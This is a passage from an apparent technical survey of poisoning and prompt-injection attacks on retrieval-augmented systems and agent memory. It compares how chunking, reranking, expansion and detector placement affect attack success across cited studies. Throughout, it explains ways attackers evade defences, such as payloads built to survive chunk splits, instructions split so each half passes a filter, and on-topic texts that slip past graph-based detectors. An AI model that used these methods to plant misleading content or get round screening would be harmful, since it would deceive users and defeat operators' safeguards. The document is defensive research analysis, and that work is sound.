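At the vendors' settings, a planted paragraph of ordinary length nearly always stays in one piece. An operator could split more of these paragraphs by shrinking the chunks and removing the overlap, but by the same formula, this would split genuine text of the same length just as often. For example, a setting that splits 46 percent of 60-token payloads also splits the same share of 60-token rules in the leave policy.

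Real conditions differ from the formula's assumptions, mostly in the attacker's favor. Attackers choose where to put a payload, and a planted document shorter than one chunk isn't split. Even when a payload is split, half of it may still work. Many systems also prefer to split text at the ends of sentences or paragraphs, which keeps most short claims whole but can break up an attack that contains such boundaries.

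### Attacks whose parts have to stay together

Early tests gave some support to chunking as a defense. Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, studied injected instructions wrapped in strings optimized to make models obey. They simulated a RAG system through the search step and counted an attack as successful only if the results contained the full wrapped instruction. Smaller chunks lowered the success rate because they split the instruction more often and left less room for the harmless surrounding text that made the chunk match the question.

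With chunks of 500 characters, which Pasquini and colleagues describe as the usual default, about 80 percent of the optimized attacks stayed whole. Handwritten attacks were split more often, mainly because they contained line breaks, where the software tended to cut. An attacker can easily avoid this by leaving out line breaks, as the optimized attacks did. The scoring was also strict, since it counted every partial instruction as a failure without checking whether a model would have followed it.

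Chunking can also separate a false claim from the text an attacker added to raise the document's rank. *Rag and Roll* (2024) tested two positions for this text, using 119 questions and just over 3,000 documents. The system gave the false answer 27 percent of the time when the added text came directly before the false claim. The rate fell to 18 percent when the text came at the start of the document, about the same as the 19 percent for a false document with no added text. Chunking is the likely cause, but this comparison varied only the position of the text, not the chunk size.

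In these results, separating the added text from the false claim removed the text's benefit but left the claim as effective as before. Chunking can also multiply an attack. In the same test, the store held one false document per question, but the model received about two chunks from it on average. The guarantee of an isolation defense such as RobustRAG holds only up to a set number of poisoned passages, and one planted document can account for more than one of them.

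### Chunking combined with reranking

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. The paper tests four attacks on two systems, one that searches whole documents and one that splits them into chunks, searches the chunks and reranks the results. Three of the attacks come from earlier work, and the paper introduces the fourth, Chunk-aware and Rerank-Consistent Poisoning (CRCP). CRCP builds a planted document out of passages that each match the question and state the false answer. The attacker doesn't need to know the chunk size. These are the success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

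| Attack | Search only | Chunking, search and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% | 13% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| CRCP | 93% | 92% |

The larger pipeline appears to defend very well against the first three attacks, but that protection depends on the attacker not having planned for chunking or reranking. An attack prepared for the pipeline lost no effectiveness. Without an attack, the larger pipeline lowered the share of correct answers only from 46 to 45 percent, and with PoisonedRAG texts in the store it raised the share from 33 to 40 percent.

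The comparison also adds chunking and reranking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. An experiment that removed parts of CRCP one at a time doesn't resolve this, because its table and the accompanying text disagree. In the table, success with GPT-4o drops from 92 percent to 56 percent without the part that targets the reranker, to 61 percent without the part that handles shifted boundaries, and to 43 percent without the part that keeps each passage coherent. The text calls the reranker part the most important and gives drops of only 19 points for coherence and 11 for boundaries.

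Nie and colleagues attribute the failure of the older attacks partly to a loss of similarity during cutting, which they measure with a signal retention rate:

SRR = max s(q, c) / s(q, D),

where s is the similarity to the question q, D is the whole planted document, and the maximum runs over its chunks c. If the document has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and its best chunk has 0.60, the rate is 0.75. They found that rerankers reliably kept chunks at rates of 0.70 or more.

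In a sample of 100 documents split into 128-character chunks, the median rate was between 0.30 and 0.34 for each of the older attacks, and every document fell below the 0.70 threshold. For CRCP, the median was 0.81, and only 7 percent of documents fell below 0.70. With 512-character chunks, the older attacks' medians were about 0.39 higher, close to the threshold.

These chunk sizes are in characters. At roughly four characters per token, 128 characters is about 32 tokens, or one sentence, and 512 characters is about 128 tokens. The severe losses therefore occurred with chunks far smaller than any of the vendors' settings.

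The low rate for PoisonedRAG is puzzling. In the black-box version, which these tests used, each text begins with the target question, and a typical question fits easily within 128 characters. The first chunk should therefore match the question about as well as the whole text does, giving a rate near 1. The measure also doesn't account for what the best chunk contains, so a chunk that repeated the question but stopped before the false claim would have a very high rate and do no harm.

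CRCP also held up well against defenses. Averaged over four models and three datasets, its success rate was 92 percent without a defense, 80 percent with InstructRAG, 74 percent with AstuteRAG, 73 percent with TrustRAG and 74 percent with SeCon-RAG, which filters texts by meaning and then checks for conflicts. Tan and colleagues had found that InstructRAG and AstuteRAG protected much better against PoisonedRAG, so the two defenses' success against that older attack was a poor guide to how well they would work against CRCP.

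Nie and colleagues explain that AstuteRAG and TrustRAG rely on agreement between documents, while CRCP needs only one passage to rank first. That explanation is incomplete, because both defenses also use the model's own knowledge. They didn't test RobustRAG, which would have been more informative because it limits each passage's influence directly. A CRCP document might still do well against RobustRAG, since several of the document's passages could reach the top-k and each would get a vote.

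### Late chunking

Late chunking embeds the entire document and then divides the resulting token vectors into chunks, instead of cutting the text first. Each chunk's vector therefore reflects the rest of the document, as *CRAwLeR* (2026), a paper on legal search, explains. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) reports that the method improved ranking quality by 1.3 to 6.5 percent on three collections. It requires no retraining, but it needs an embedding model that can process long documents and gives access to its token vectors.

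Late chunking weakened CRCP when the chunks were very small. With 128-character chunks, the attack succeeded on roughly 80 to 86 percent of questions under ordinary chunking and 70 to 77 percent under late chunking. With 512-character chunks, it succeeded on around 90 percent under both methods. Nie and colleagues argue that context from the whole document dilutes a signal the attacker has concentrated in one place. This explanation is plausible, and the effect could be stronger for a short payload in a long genuine document than for CRCP, whose documents are poisoned throughout.

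Late chunking could also help some attacks. In *Rag and Roll*, text that raised a document's rank stopped helping when it was far from the false claim. Late chunking would add some of that distant text's meaning to the chunk with the claim, which could restore the text's effect. The late-chunking results don't test this because they cover only CRCP, whose passages each work alone.

Contextual retrieval, a method from Anthropic, raises a similar concern. It adds a short explanation of each chunk's place in the document before embedding the chunk. According to *CRAwLeR*, this cut failed searches by 35 percent in Anthropic's tests, and by 67 percent when combined with keyword search and reranking. A language model usually writes these explanations from the full document, so a planted passage could affect the explanations of harmless chunks around it. None of the experiments in this section measured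 this effect.

### Short payloads and long documents

Small chunks also fail to stop a short payload that still works after being split. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write planted texts of at most 40 tokens, and rewarded it when at least one part of a text remained effective after a random split. They placed one such text per question inside an otherwise harmless document. The target system used 128-token chunks and gave the best three to its language model.

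On questions about Harry Potter, Confundo succeeded 88 percent of the time with each of two models. AuthChain, the best of four older attacks, reached 54 percent with one of those models. Without its training for document processing, Confundo's success rate fell to 62 percent with one model and 59 percent with the other.

The survival formula predicts almost exactly this drop. Without overlap, a 40-token payload stays whole in 128-token chunks 70 percent of the time. If whole payloads succeeded 88 percent of the time and split ones never did, the overall rate would be 61 percent. Some of the agreement may be luck, because the training changed the texts in other ways and not every text used all 40 tokens. But without that training, the search still returned poisoned text for 91 percent of questions, so most of the failures came after retrieval, which is consistent with the model receiving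 fragments.

Larger chunks made Confundo slightly less effective, because a short payload has less influence on a long chunk. Some older attacks worked better with larger chunks, which split them less often. An operator who changes the chunk size to stop one kind of attack may therefore help another. Hu and colleagues warn that testing a chunked system only with older attacks can create a false sense of security.

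When they added a reranker to the chunked system, Confundo's success rate fell from 88 to 78 percent, while AuthChain's stayed at about 55 percent. Zheng and colleagues had also found little benefit from ordinary rerankers. These results make it less likely that reranking alone caused the collapse of the older attacks in the CRCP experiment, though the experiments used different rerankers and attacks.

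In a case study, Hu and colleagues tried the same attack on a long web page. They hid planted texts in the code of an academic homepage to test whether site owners could use poisoning against unauthorized copying. A system that had copied the page could answer 40 questions about its subject before the change and 2 afterwards.

Chunks of the size vendors recommend provided no protection in the October 2026 study by Chen and colleagues. They attacked stores that use HNSW, an index that links each vector to its near neighbors so a search examines only part of the store. For each topic, they planted 40 or 60 documents that recommended a product or practice, such as payday loans for people in debt, and asked thousands of questions that the attacker had not seen. They then rebuilt the index with 512-token chunks that overlapped by 128 tokens.

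With 40 planted documents in a store of 2 million Wikipedia documents, the attack success rate was 29.5 percent without chunking and 29.7 percent with it. Across all the store sizes and both numbers of planted documents, chunking raised the rate by 0.02 to 0.36 percentage points.

One reason is that the planted documents repeated the claim throughout, so nearly any piece would contain it. They were also short. The paper reports that the longer kind averaged 318 words, which it estimates at 580 to 650 tokens, enough for two chunks. But English text usually has about 1.3 tokens per word, which would make these documents about 410 tokens long. If so, most of them fitted in one chunk and the test rarely split them.

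The same problem affects the factorial experiment by Pereira and colleagues, which compared chunks of 512 and 768 tokens and overlaps of 64 and 100. None of their six measures changed consistently. Each planted text was a single paragraph, which would normally fit in one 512-token chunk. The formula gives a survival rate of at least 92 percent for all four combinations, even for a 100-token payload at a random position in a long document. The experiment is good evidence that operators gain nothing by choosing between these common settings, but it provides no evidence about much smaller chunks.

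### Why the results differ

The table puts the chunk sizes on one scale, again assuming four characters per token.

| Experiment | Chunk size in tokens | What the attacker planted | Prepared for cutting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | about 125 | One wrapped instruction | Yes | About 80% retrieved whole |
| Nie and colleagues, older attacks | about 32 to 128 | Texts written to work as a whole | No | Success fell to 13–32% on Natural Questions with GPT-4o, with reranking |
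| Nie and colleagues, CRCP | about 32 to 128 | Passages that each work alone | Yes | 70–94% success |
| Hu and colleagues | 128 | One text of up to 40 tokens | Yes | 88% success; 59–62% without preparation |
| Chen and colleagues | 512 | Short documents that repeat one claim | Not specifically | No loss |
| Pereira and colleagues | 512 and 768 | One paragraph | No | No consistent difference |

Chunking seems to help most when the chunks are about the length of the payload or shorter, the payload's parts depend on one another, and the attacker hasn't planned for the payload to be split. Chunks several times longer than the payload rarely split it. If the chunks are small, an attacker can shorten or repeat the payload without knowing the exact chunk size.

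Chunking therefore has little value as a security measure. Operators can reasonably choose the chunk size that gives the best answers, as Hu and colleagues did when they picked 128 tokens, and rely on other defenses to stop poisoned content.

### Rejoining the fragments after the search

Small chunks are good for searching because each covers one subject, but they often leave out context that the model needs. Many systems therefore expand the results before passing them to the model. Neighbor expansion adds the chunks on either side of each result, while parent-document expansion replaces each result with the larger section that contains it.

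Expanding search results with surrounding text can undo any protection that chunking gave. With 128-token chunks and no overlap, a boundary splits the 60-token payload 46 percent of the time, leaving the two pieces in neighboring chunks. If the search returns either chunk and the system adds a neighbor on each side, the model receives the whole payload within 384 tokens of continuous text. The payload's chance of surviving whole rises from 54 percent to 100 percent, provided that at least one fragment ranks high enough to be retrieved. If the system returns parent documents instead, the survival formula still applies, but C becomes the size of the parent section.

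The search can also return both fragments as separate results, and a capable model may put them together without any expansion. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Divide and Inject* that AI agents can act on an instruction recombined from incomplete fragments, even when the fragments arrive in separate tool outputs.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests poisoned documents with and without neighbor or parent expansion. It is fairly safe to say that expansion restores a split payload, because this follows from how the software works, but how often it would change an answer is unknown. Expansion also brings in more genuine text from around the payload, which could weaken the attack, as larger chunks slightly weakened Confundo.

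### Screening before chunking, after chunking or after expansion

The risk is greatest when a filter examines small chunks and the model then reads those chunks with their surrounding text. If chunking splits a planted instruction, each half may look harmless and pass the filter before the system rejoins them. This turns an ordinary attack into a split attack without any work by the attacker.

| Point of screening | What the detector examines | Chance that it receives the 60-token payload whole |
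|---|---|---|
| Before chunking | The full document | 100%, if it can process the full document |
| After chunking (128 tokens, no overlap) | One chunk at a time | 54% |
| After expansion (one neighbor on each side) | The text that the model will receive | 100%, if the search found either fragment |

Screening a document before chunking it can miss attacks because many detectors can't process a full document. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a comparison of 14 detectors for injected instructions, shows that ten accept at most 512 tokens at a time, and seven of those ten cut off longer texts. A two-page policy of 6,000 characters is about 1,500 tokens, so these seven would examine only the first third and miss an instruction on the second page.

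The detector can instead score the document in windows and keep the highest score. The survival formula applies to these windows too. All three versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's detector, divide long texts into 512-token segments. If the segments don't overlap, a 60-token payload would fall whole within one segment 88 percent of the time. Another detector, Sheltron, uses 1,024-token windows that start every 768 tokens, so any payload of up to 257 tokens fits whole in at least one window. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests detectors on web pages, also uses overlapping windows so that an injection's position doesn't affect the score.

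Overlapping windows solve only the problem of a boundary that happens to split an attack. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) shows that an attacker can spread the suspicious words so thinly that no single window contains enough of them to trigger detection, and overlap catches only some of these cases.

More windows also mean more false alarms. If each window of clean text has a chance p of triggering the detector, and the windows are independent, then a clean document with w windows triggers it with probability

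1 − (1 − p)ʷ.

If a detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of clean windows, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 1 percent of clean documents with ten windows and 9.5 percent of those with 100. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) measured a similar effect with a detector that uses very short windows, on 500 clean and 500 attacked documents at each of seven lengths. A threshold low enough to catch every attack flagged 0.2 percent of clean 20-word documents but 29.6 percent of clean 2,000-word documents. A stricter threshold flagged no clean documents and still caught at least 95 percent of attacks at every length. It therefore seems worthwhile to vary the threshold with document length, as the paper recommends, and to accept a few missed attacks.

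Screening after chunking avoids the length limit, since most chunks fit within one window. A false alarm also removes only one chunk instead of a whole document. The weakness is that chunking can split a payload so that no single chunk contains all of it. Overlap between chunks keeps more payloads whole, which helps the attacker if they reach the model but also lets a filter that examines every chunk check them whole. An operator who screens chunks should therefore use a generous overlap.

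Screening after expansion lets the detector examine exactly what the model will read. But the detector has to run for every question, and the text is long again. Five results expanded to 384 tokens each total 1,920 tokens, nearly four times what most of the detectors accept.

Operators can use less compute by screening at ingestion, with overlapping windows at least as wide as the expanded text. If the system will later expand results to 384 tokens, the operator can scan each document in 512-token windows that start every 128 tokens. Any 384-token passage then falls whole within one of the windows, so the detector examines everything that a single expanded result can contain. Because this scan covers one document at a time, it can't show what happens when the search combines passages from several documents.

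Some documents, by contrast, are harmless as a whole but misleading in pieces. A staff FAQ might mention the mistaken belief that fifteen days of leave carry over and correct it in the next sentence. If a chunk boundary separates the two sentences, the first reads as a false claim from a genuine document. An attacker could write such a document deliberately, and a reviewer who read all of it would have good reason to approve it. Only a check on the chunks or the final context could catch this, and expansion would help by restoring the correction.

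None of these papers compares all three screening points on the same attacks. Operators can learn part of the answer from their own systems without using attack text. They can insert a harmless marker sentence at many positions in test documents, ask questions that should retrieve it, and count how often the detector and the model each receive it whole. If the model receives the sentence whole when the detector got it only in pieces, the detector is in the wrong place or its windows are too small.

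## Whether a document can be judged before it is combined with others

A detector that processes each document in full still examines one document at a time. That is enough when the harm is in a single text, which is an assumption behind the case for early screening. In a split attack the harm comes from a combination of texts, and in a dormant attack it comes from a later situation, so a check at upload may have nothing to find.

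Ordinary documents combine in the same way. Suppose an employee in a company's Lyon office asks how many days of leave carry over. The answer requires both the staff handbook, which applies the Brussels leave rules to Lyon, and the Brussels policy, which lets staff carry over eight days. An attacker could plant two documents of the same form, one applying the Geneva rules to Lyon and the other letting Geneva staff carry over fifteen days. A reviewer who saw only one of them would have little reason to object.

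A per-document check gives a text the same verdict regardless of which other texts accompany it. If the text is harmful in one combination and useful in another, the check must be wrong in one case. Gao and colleagues, who created the MemPoison benchmark, call this a structural blind spot. They argue that a check at storage must either admit the plausible pieces of an attack or block useful information. The argument is valid, but it applies only to attacks made up entirely of texts that could be innocent, and their own results suggest that many attacks include at least one text that could not be.

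### Direct, split and dormant attacks on agent memory

MemPoison contains 1,227 cases in which an attacker plants harmful notes in an AI agent's long-term memory and a later request retrieves them. In 353 direct attacks, a single record is openly harmful. Another 253 attacks are split over several records, and 621 are dormant. Gao and colleagues ran every case on ten models, including Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-5, with three ways of storing memory. The agent received the three records that best matched each request. The table shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted.

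| Defense | Where it acts | Direct | Split | Dormant | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% |
| Consistency check | Storage | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% |
| Language model as judge | Storage | 12% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Novelty filter | Storage | 41% | 20% | 54% | 43% |
| Source-weighted retrieval | Search | 44% | 17% | 72% | 52% |
| Mixed defense | Storage and search | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% |

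The mixed defense combines the consistency check, the novelty filter and source-weighted retrieval. It did best at all three levels, partly because its components catch different attacks.

Source-weighted retrieval multiplies each record's relevance score by a weight for its origin, such as 0.7 for a user's message and 0.3 for a message from another agent. It cut split attacks by two-thirds because they need all their pieces at once, but it barely affected direct and dormant attacks, which need only one record to reach the model. Suppose each piece has an 80 percent chance of reaching the model, independently of the others, and a lower weight reduces this to 50 percent. The chance that a one-piece attack reaches the model drops from 80 to 50 percent, while the chance that all three pieces of a three-piece attack do so drops from 51 to 12.5 percent.

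This protection depends on retrieving few records. When Gao and colleagues increased the number of retrieved records in the undefended system, split attacks became much more successful, with the steepest rise starting at about two records. When all the attacker's records reached the model, split attacks succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for dormant attacks and 37 percent for direct ones.

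The consistency check compares each new record x with every trusted record m already in memory and computes a risk score,

r(x, m) = min(1, 0.45·a + 0.35·s + 0.20·u),

where a measures how far the two records share words, s marks a conflict over a detail such as a web or email address, and u marks language that announces a change. The system rejects the record if its highest score exceeds 0.58. Take a note announcing that a company's server has moved to a new address. With a word overlap of 0.6, it scores 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82, and the system rejects it. A note that merely mentions a second server scores at most 0.45, so it always gets through.

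However, one piece of a split attack usually has to supply the harmful detail. If that piece conflicts with a trusted address, it fails the check at a word overlap of only about 0.51, even without any language of change. This probably explains much of the check's success against split attacks, which it cut by 56 percent, compared with 64 percent for dormant attacks and 89 percent for direct ones.

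The language-model judge shows even less sign of a blind spot. It removed 75 percent of successful dormant attacks and 73 percent of successful direct ones. A dormant note delays the harm but doesn't necessarily hide it. An instruction to copy the month-end financial report to an outside address may do nothing for weeks, but anyone who reads it can see what it would do.

Catching one piece of a split attack also does a lot of good. Gao and colleagues removed records from the model's context and measured how much less closely its response matched the attacker's goal. They defined the interaction between two pieces as

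Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂,

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the effects of removing each piece alone and Δ₁₂ is the effect of removing both. If the pieces acted independently, Ω would be 0, and removing one would on average give half the benefit of removing both. If each piece were essential, removing either would give the full benefit. They measured 0.478 for Δ₁₂ and 0.176 for Ω, so the two single effects add up to 0.654 and average 0.327. Removing one piece therefore gave about 68 percent of the benefit of removing both.

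These results are good evidence for checking texts at storage, but weaker evidence for judging each text alone. The consistency check compares each text with trusted earlier records, and the judge also received a summary of existing memory. Both comparisons happen before anyone knows what the agent will later retrieve.

The benchmark also gives little evidence of how many genuine updates the checks would block. The agent kept about 94 percent accuracy on clean tasks under the consistency check, but the system had admitted the clean records without checking them. Gao and colleagues set the thresholds to keep about 85 percent of clean memory in a separate sample, which suggests an operator might lose around one genuine update in seven. They also tested a rule that rejects every new record. It cut attack success to 3.7 percent, lower than any real defense, but the agent then answered only 2.2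 percent of the questions that depended on a legitimate update.

MemPoison tests agent memory, and its results may not transfer to document stores. More than half of its cases (661) concern a user's preferences, and only 277 concern false facts. The results also depend on the size of the store. When GPT-5 used the memory system Mem0 with embedding search, expanding the store from 50 to 500 records reduced the success rate of split attacks from 38 to 8 percent and that of dormant attacks from 51 to 32 percent. The extra records probably kept some pieces of the attacks out of the search results, but this protection is much weaker if the attacker can write each piece to rank highly.

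### Two planted texts that imply a false answer

In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked document stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages with just two planted texts per question. One text attaches the false answer to a similar subject, and the other links that subject to the one in the question. Neither text connects the false answer to the real subject, so the model has to combine the two to reach it. The planted documents about Geneva in the Lyon example work the same way.

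Both texts reached the top ten for 95 to 100 percent of questions, depending on the dataset and retriever. InceptionRAG succeeded on 88 percent of Natural Questions targets when Gemini 2.0 Flash generated the answers, although clean passages outnumbered planted ones four to one. PoisonedRAG, also limited to two texts, succeeded on 32 percent. The table shows how often InceptionRAG still succeeded when each of five filters was applied to the retrieved passages.

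| Filter | What it examines | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |
| AVFilter | How unevenly the model's attention falls on the passages | 72.3% | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| FilterRAG | Density of relevant words in each passage | 40.6% | 15.3% | 57.0% |
| RAGForensics | Each passage, judged by a language model | 48.0% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| MIS | Contradictions between pairs of passages | 56.5% | 78.6% | 76.0% |
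| RAGDefender | Groups of unusually similar passages | 28.9% | 24.4% | 42.3% |

Filters that compare passages did not consistently stop more split attacks than those that judge each passage alone. On Natural Questions, RAGDefender and AVFilter both compare passages, but RAGDefender let through the fewest attacks and AVFilter the most. FilterRAG and RAGForensics, which judge passages one at a time, fell in between. On HotpotQA, a per-document check did best.

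MIS keeps the largest group of passages in which no two contradict each other. This can miss contradictions, because three statements can be inconsistent even if every pair is consistent. For example, one planted text might state that Lyon follows the Geneva rules and another that Geneva allows fifteen days, while the correct passage states that Lyon allows eight. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. A filter that tests only pairs could therefore keep all three.

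RAGDefender may do relatively well mostly because the two planted texts are similar to each other, rather than because of the attack's logic. Both begin with the target question and end with keywords from it. An attacker who could get them retrieved with less repetition would probably give RAGDefender less to detect.

The planted texts are also more suspicious individually than one would expect in a split attack. Each ends with a phrase asserting that its content is authoritative or that the two subjects are equivalent, and a detector could look for such phrases in a single document. Without these phrases, the attack succeeded on 42 percent of Natural Questions targets, less than half the full rate. That figure is a better estimate of what the combination achieves by itself, and it is still high for two texts among ten.

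Zhang and colleagues also let the attacker query the target system up to 25 times per question, trying different phrases until one worked. With a single fixed pair of phrases, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions was 50 percent. An attacker who can't test the system, as in the original PoisonedRAG experiments, should expect a rate closer to that.

More capable models were generally more vulnerable. The attack succeeded on only 46 percent of Natural Questions targets with Llama-2-7B, which often failed to connect the two texts. A model also needs to combine evidence to answer the Lyon question correctly, so operators who avoid the attack by choosing a model that reasons poorly would lose some of the value of retrieval.

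### Isolation and questions that need several documents

Zhang and colleagues propose HODOR, an isolation defense that takes a majority vote much like the one behind RobustRAG's guarantee. It reduced InceptionRAG's success across the datasets and models they tested. One of the attack's texts links the two subjects but contains no answer. The other answers a different question. Even if the model wrongly uses that answer, the attacker gets only one vote, and the genuine passages can outvote it.

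Isolation has the same effect on genuine documents that answer a question only in combination. For the Lyon question, the handbook doesn't contain the number, and the Brussels policy doesn't indicate that its number applies to Lyon, so a careful model given either one alone would decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues found a marked drop in accuracy on HotpotQA even without an attack, because many of its questions require evidence from several passages.

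The loss can also make a simpler attack possible. When no single genuine document answers the question, the correct answer gets no votes, so one planted text that gives the false answer directly could win by one vote to none. An operator can prevent this by requiring at least two or three matching answers, but the system would then refuse to answer the Lyon question even when nobody is attacking it.

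Larger groups do not solve the problem by themselves. If the system asked the model the question with every pair of ten passages, it would need 45 calls instead of ten. The pair with the handbook and the Brussels policy would produce the right answer and the planted pair would produce the false one, so each answer would get one vote. Extra copies of the evidence would help whichever side had more. With three genuine documents for each half of the argument, nine pairs would give the right answer, but an attacker who planted three for each half would also get nine.

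It might be better to combine documents only when reading each one separately fails to produce a supported answer. Most Natural Questions targets need only one passage, so a planted chain would often have no chance to work. The model would still have to combine documents for questions like the one about Lyon, but the operator could limit any extra checks and warnings to those questions. None of the papers in this section tests this approach.

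SDAG, the defense that limits attention between retrieved documents, is a milder form of separation. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that it substantially reduced attack success and often improved accuracy over ordinary attention. Because the model can still draw on all the documents as it writes, SDAG may preserve more useful combinations of information than a vote does, but the model could probably still combine two planted texts.

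### Weak support spread over several documents

An attacker can also spread a false claim across several documents, so that losing one weakens the attack but does not necessarily stop it. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) planted five short documents per question, each supporting the same false answer in a different way. About a fifth of each document (19 to 29 words in a paragraph of 120) served the attack, and the rest was harmless background.

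As in their earlier study of direct poisoning, they used regression to separate the effects of each setting, this time across 108 configurations.

| Change | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|
| Poisoning both databases instead of one | +11.0 points |
| From Llama 4 Scout to gpt-oss-120b | +8.8 points |
| Adding a second database | −8.4 points |
| From two to five retrieved texts | +7.6 points |
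| From BM25 to graph-based search | −6.4 points |

The second database was a copy of the first, so it helped by adding clean text, and only while it stayed clean. With both databases poisoned, the estimated effects add up to an attack success rate 2.6 points higher than with a single poisoned database. Adding sources therefore helps only if the attacker can't write to them too.

Retrieving five texts instead of two raised the chance of getting at least one planted document by 14 percentage points. Like the MemPoison results, this suggests that passing many texts to the model gives attacks spread across several documents more opportunities.

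Pereira and colleagues conclude that distributing the poison weakens the protection a good retriever provides. Graph-based search lowered the success of direct poisoning by 14.3 points, more than twice its reduction for the distributed attack. But the effect of switching language models also fell by about half, from 16.9 to 8.8 points. The distributed attack may have been weaker overall, leaving less room for any setting to change the result.

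Their evidence that the documents are hard to detect is limited. They scored each sentence for visible signs of poisoning and found that most of the distributed poison counted as normal, unlike the direct poison. But a sentence that contains the false answer gets 45 of 100 points for that alone, so documents written to mention it less will score lower. Scoring also requires knowing both the correct answer and the attacker's answer, which a real defender wouldn't have. They showed that the poison is less explicit, but they didn't test whether a working detector would miss it.

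### Whether a malicious chain looks different from an ordinary one

A set-level check is useful only if it can distinguish an attack from a normal combination of documents. *TopoGuard* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) looks for a difference in how closely the retrieved texts are related. In its version of a split attack, every document may be true. One might describe a manufacturer's plant in a city, and another might describe that city as a centre of drug trafficking. A model that combines them could falsely associate the company with the drug trade.

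To confirm that this can happen, they gave 50 such sets of documents to Llama-3-8B without a search step. The model produced the false answer in 17 cases (34 percent) and declined to answer in another 36 percent.

TopoGuard splits the retrieved documents into sentences and links each sentence to its four nearest neighbours, weighting the links by similarity. An ordinary argument should form a well-connected network, because its documents share people, places or subjects. The texts in a split attack should fall into groups with only weak links between them.

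The basic version measures this with λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the normalised Laplacian, which describes the network's links. λ₂ is 0 when the network has separate parts and rises as they become better connected. The suspicion score is

s = 1 − min(λ₂, 1),

so two completely unconnected groups score 1. Other versions look for clusters directly or also count the names that documents share.

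Dahal and Xiong built a large test set by replacing one of the two supporting documents for each question with a relevant but distant document. They set each detector to flag about 1 percent of clean cases.

| Detector | Attacks caught, HotpotQA | Attacks caught, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 2, a content-safety filter | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| TopoGuard, λ₂ only | 26.6% | 5.7% |
| TopoGuard, clusters | 35.1% | 7.3% |
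| TopoGuard, λ₂ and shared names | 32.6% | 5.6% |

The safety filter performed little better than chance, but this isn't a fair test of per-document checks, because Dahal and Xiong gave it all the retrieved text at once and it could have detected the combination. A more plausible explanation for its failure is that developers train such filters to recognise harmful content, such as hate speech or help with crimes, rather than misleading links between two factual statements.

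TopoGuard caught about a third of the attacks on HotpotQA and ran in under a millisecond. The version that counts shared names still worked when attackers added filler or connecting text, catching 38 to 57 percent of those attacks. The added text often made the combination look stranger.

MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four steps and often cross unrelated subjects, shows the limits of the method. Dahal and Xiong measured the distance between the two documents in each set as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their average embeddings. On HotpotQA, the distance averaged 0.54 for genuine sets and 0.88 for attacks. But it averaged 0.95 in the quarter of genuine MuSiQue sets with the largest distances, so by this measure they looked more suspicious than the HotpotQA attacks.

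In a separate test, the version with shared names wrongly flagged 0.85 percent of ordinary MuSiQue questions. All of these false alarms came from the quarter of questions with the most distant documents, where it flagged 3.4 percent. It had caught only 5.6 percent of MuSiQue attacks, so an alarm on this kind of question is weak evidence of an attack. An operator who blocked every flagged question would mostly block people with unusual but legitimate requests.

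The mathematical guarantee doesn't remove this difficulty. It assumes that attack networks have a conductance of at most δ and genuine ones at least ε, where conductance measures how strongly the most weakly linked parts of a network connect. The condition for separating them is

ε ≥ 2√δ.

If attacks have a conductance of up to 0.04, every genuine network must reach at least 0.4. MuSiQue's distant documents seem unlikely to meet this condition. Dahal and Xiong also say that the step showing errors shrink rapidly with more text is heuristic, because the links in these networks are not independent.

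An attacker can avoid the signal by staying on topic. When Dahal and Xiong chose the replacement document from those most similar to the genuine one, TopoGuard caught at most 1.4 percent of attacks, close to its false-alarm rate. They did not test InceptionRAG, but its two texts would probably look well connected too, because both contain the target question and refer to the same stand-in subject.

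Simple poison causes a similar failure. With one PoisonedRAG sentence among six, the basic version of TopoGuard had an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, because the sentence closely matched the subject. TopoGuard therefore needs to be combined with other checks, as Dahal and Xiong recommend.

As with perplexity filters, most alarms would be false because attacks are rare. Even at the HotpotQA rates, if attackers targeted one in every 10,000 questions, TopoGuard would catch about 33 attacks per million questions and wrongly flag about 10,000 other questions. Dahal and Xiong suggest milder responses than blocking, such as searching again, sending the question to a more expensive checker or having the model qualify claims that depend on several documents. A setting that works for one system may also fail in another. A TopoGuard threshold set for six retrieved sentences flagged 5.2 to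 6.5 percent of clean cases when the system retrieved ten.

Another approach is to require support for each claim instead of examining the shape of the whole set. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maps how claims in different documents support or contradict one another. The system answers either from a consistent set of claims that several sources support or from the model's own knowledge alone. This could remove a planted chain if each step appeared in only one document. But it could also discard the genuine chain, because the rule applying the Brussels policy to Lyon might appear in only one document too.

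The genuine and malicious answers about Lyon have the same logical form, and their documents could be equally similar. The answers differ in whether someone with the authority to do so applied the Brussels or the Geneva rules to Lyon. A system could test this by tracing every step of the argument to its source, if each chunk still has its provenance attached when the model combines it with others.

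## How much each stage adds when several are defended

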